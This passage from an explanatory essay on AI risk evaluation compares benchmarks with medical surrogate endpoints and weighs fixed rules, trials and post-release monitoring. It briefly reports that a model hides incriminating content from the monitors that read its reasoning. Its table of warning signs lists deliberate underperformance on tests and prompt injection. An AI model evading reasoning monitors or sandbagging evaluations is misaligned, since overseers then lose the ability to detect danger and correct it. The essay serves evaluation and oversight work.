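The extra beats really did predict death. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and a count of extra beats didn't capture those effects. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate needs beyond correlation. His conditions, as textbooks usually list them, translate readily to a benchmark that stands in for uplift:

| Condition in medicine | Equivalent for a benchmark |
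|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | A new model gets a different score |
| The treatment changes the real outcome | People's success changes when they use the new model |
| The surrogate predicts the real outcome | People do better with higher-scoring models |
| Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference | Two models with the same score help people equally |

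The last condition is by far the hardest to meet. Suppose two models both score 80 per cent on a biology test. The older one raises novices' success rate from 10 to 12 per cent. The newer one raises it from 10 to 20 per cent, because it helps them work out what went wrong and can interpret a photograph of the cells. Uplift has risen from 1.2-fold to 2-fold, but the test score hasn't changed. The test could still correlate strongly with uplift across all models, because very weak models score poorly and provide little uplift.

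A benchmark is most reliable as a surrogate when new models differ from old ones mainly in how much of the same ability they have, and least reliable after a change in training methods, tools or the way people use models.

Proving that a surrogate works takes many comparisons. Medical statisticians often look across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In laboratory biology, AI researchers have only one large trial, which used a mixture of models. For now, a biology benchmark can help researchers decide which models need closer study, but nobody has shown that it can replace that study.

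### Rules, trials or monitoring

Some people prefer cheap, uniform rules, such as a compute threshold or a fixed set of benchmarks. Developers can predict what these rules require, small regulators can enforce them, and a company can't argue its way out of an inconvenient result.

The companies' own frameworks give this view some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check whether it has kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so firmer commitments are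 possible. The paper doesn't call for cheap tests in particular, and a firm rule can include a costly study. A fixed rule also needs a review date, so that the company doesn't keep using a screen that has stopped working.

Supporters of controlled trials can point to CAST, where doctors had a plausible theory and a measurable improvement, and only a randomised trial revealed the harm. Similarly, a trial of AI can show whether people achieve more with a model than without it, which no test of the model alone can establish. This is a strong reason to use trials to check cheap indicators, but a weaker reason to make each release wait for one, because trials are slow and a small one can easily miss a real effect. If regulators made trials decisive, they would need to say in advance what happens after an inconclusive result. Otherwise a developer could benefit from running a trial too small to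 find anything.

The third option is to release models and monitor what people do with them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that this often suits harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, better than testing before release. The argument is reasonable because the effect of propaganda depends on its audience and how widely it spreads, and a laboratory can't easily reproduce either. Monitoring also covers real users and real safeguards.

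Monitoring comes too late for harm that happens quickly and can't be undone. One of the criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for the dangers it tracks most closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. A company also can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Even on the company's own servers, monitoring may become less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

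Whether to buy the costlier measure depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible. For common and recoverable harms such as spam or minor fraud, a cheap test before release and good monitoring afterwards may be enough. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the developer should have convincing evidence before leaving safeguards off. Passing a cheap screen is convincing only if someone has recently checked the screen against a costlier measure.

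### Signs that an indicator needs rechecking

People who rely on a cheap indicator can often notice that something is wrong before they pay for a new study.

| What people observe | Possible problem | Cheap first check |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models score close to the maximum | The ceiling hides further growth | Compare failure rates, and add harder tasks |
| Scores keep rising as the test budget grows | The usual budget cuts models off too early | Run a sample of tasks with ten times the budget |
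| Models do much better on old questions than on new ones | Training included the old questions | Write a small set of fresh questions |
| A model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, or mentions in its reasoning that it is in a test | Poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance | Retest with different prompts and more realistic tasks |
| Two indicators that used to rise together start to diverge | One of them no longer follows the risk | Examine the models on which they disagree most |
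| Developers adopt a new training method or kind of tool | Calibration on older models no longer applies | Replay questions from an old study |
| The screen raises fewer alarms while models improve | Its catch rate has fallen | Run it on models already known to be dangerous |
| An incident involves an ability that tests had not found | The tests miss a route to harm | Retest the model involved, with the tools it had at the time |

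Astra's system card contains examples of the first sign. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model, because recent models had saturated them. On another such test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. This gain of less than 4 points meant that the share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent.

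A single sign doesn't prove that an indicator has failed. Fewer alarms could mean that models have become safer, and two indicators may diverge because one has improved. A cheap check can settle some of these questions within days. A costly study is most worthwhile when several signs appear together, or when someone is about to use the indicator to decide whether a dangerous model goes without safeguards.

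Some failures produce no visible sign, so an indicator also needs a date for its next check. In the earlier example, the screen starts with a catch rate of 90 per cent and becomes worse than no test when that rate falls to about 62 per cent. This takes 14 months if the rate falls by 2 points a month, and less than six if it falls by 5. Evaluators can't know the rate of decline until they have checked the screen at least twice, so the second check should come early.
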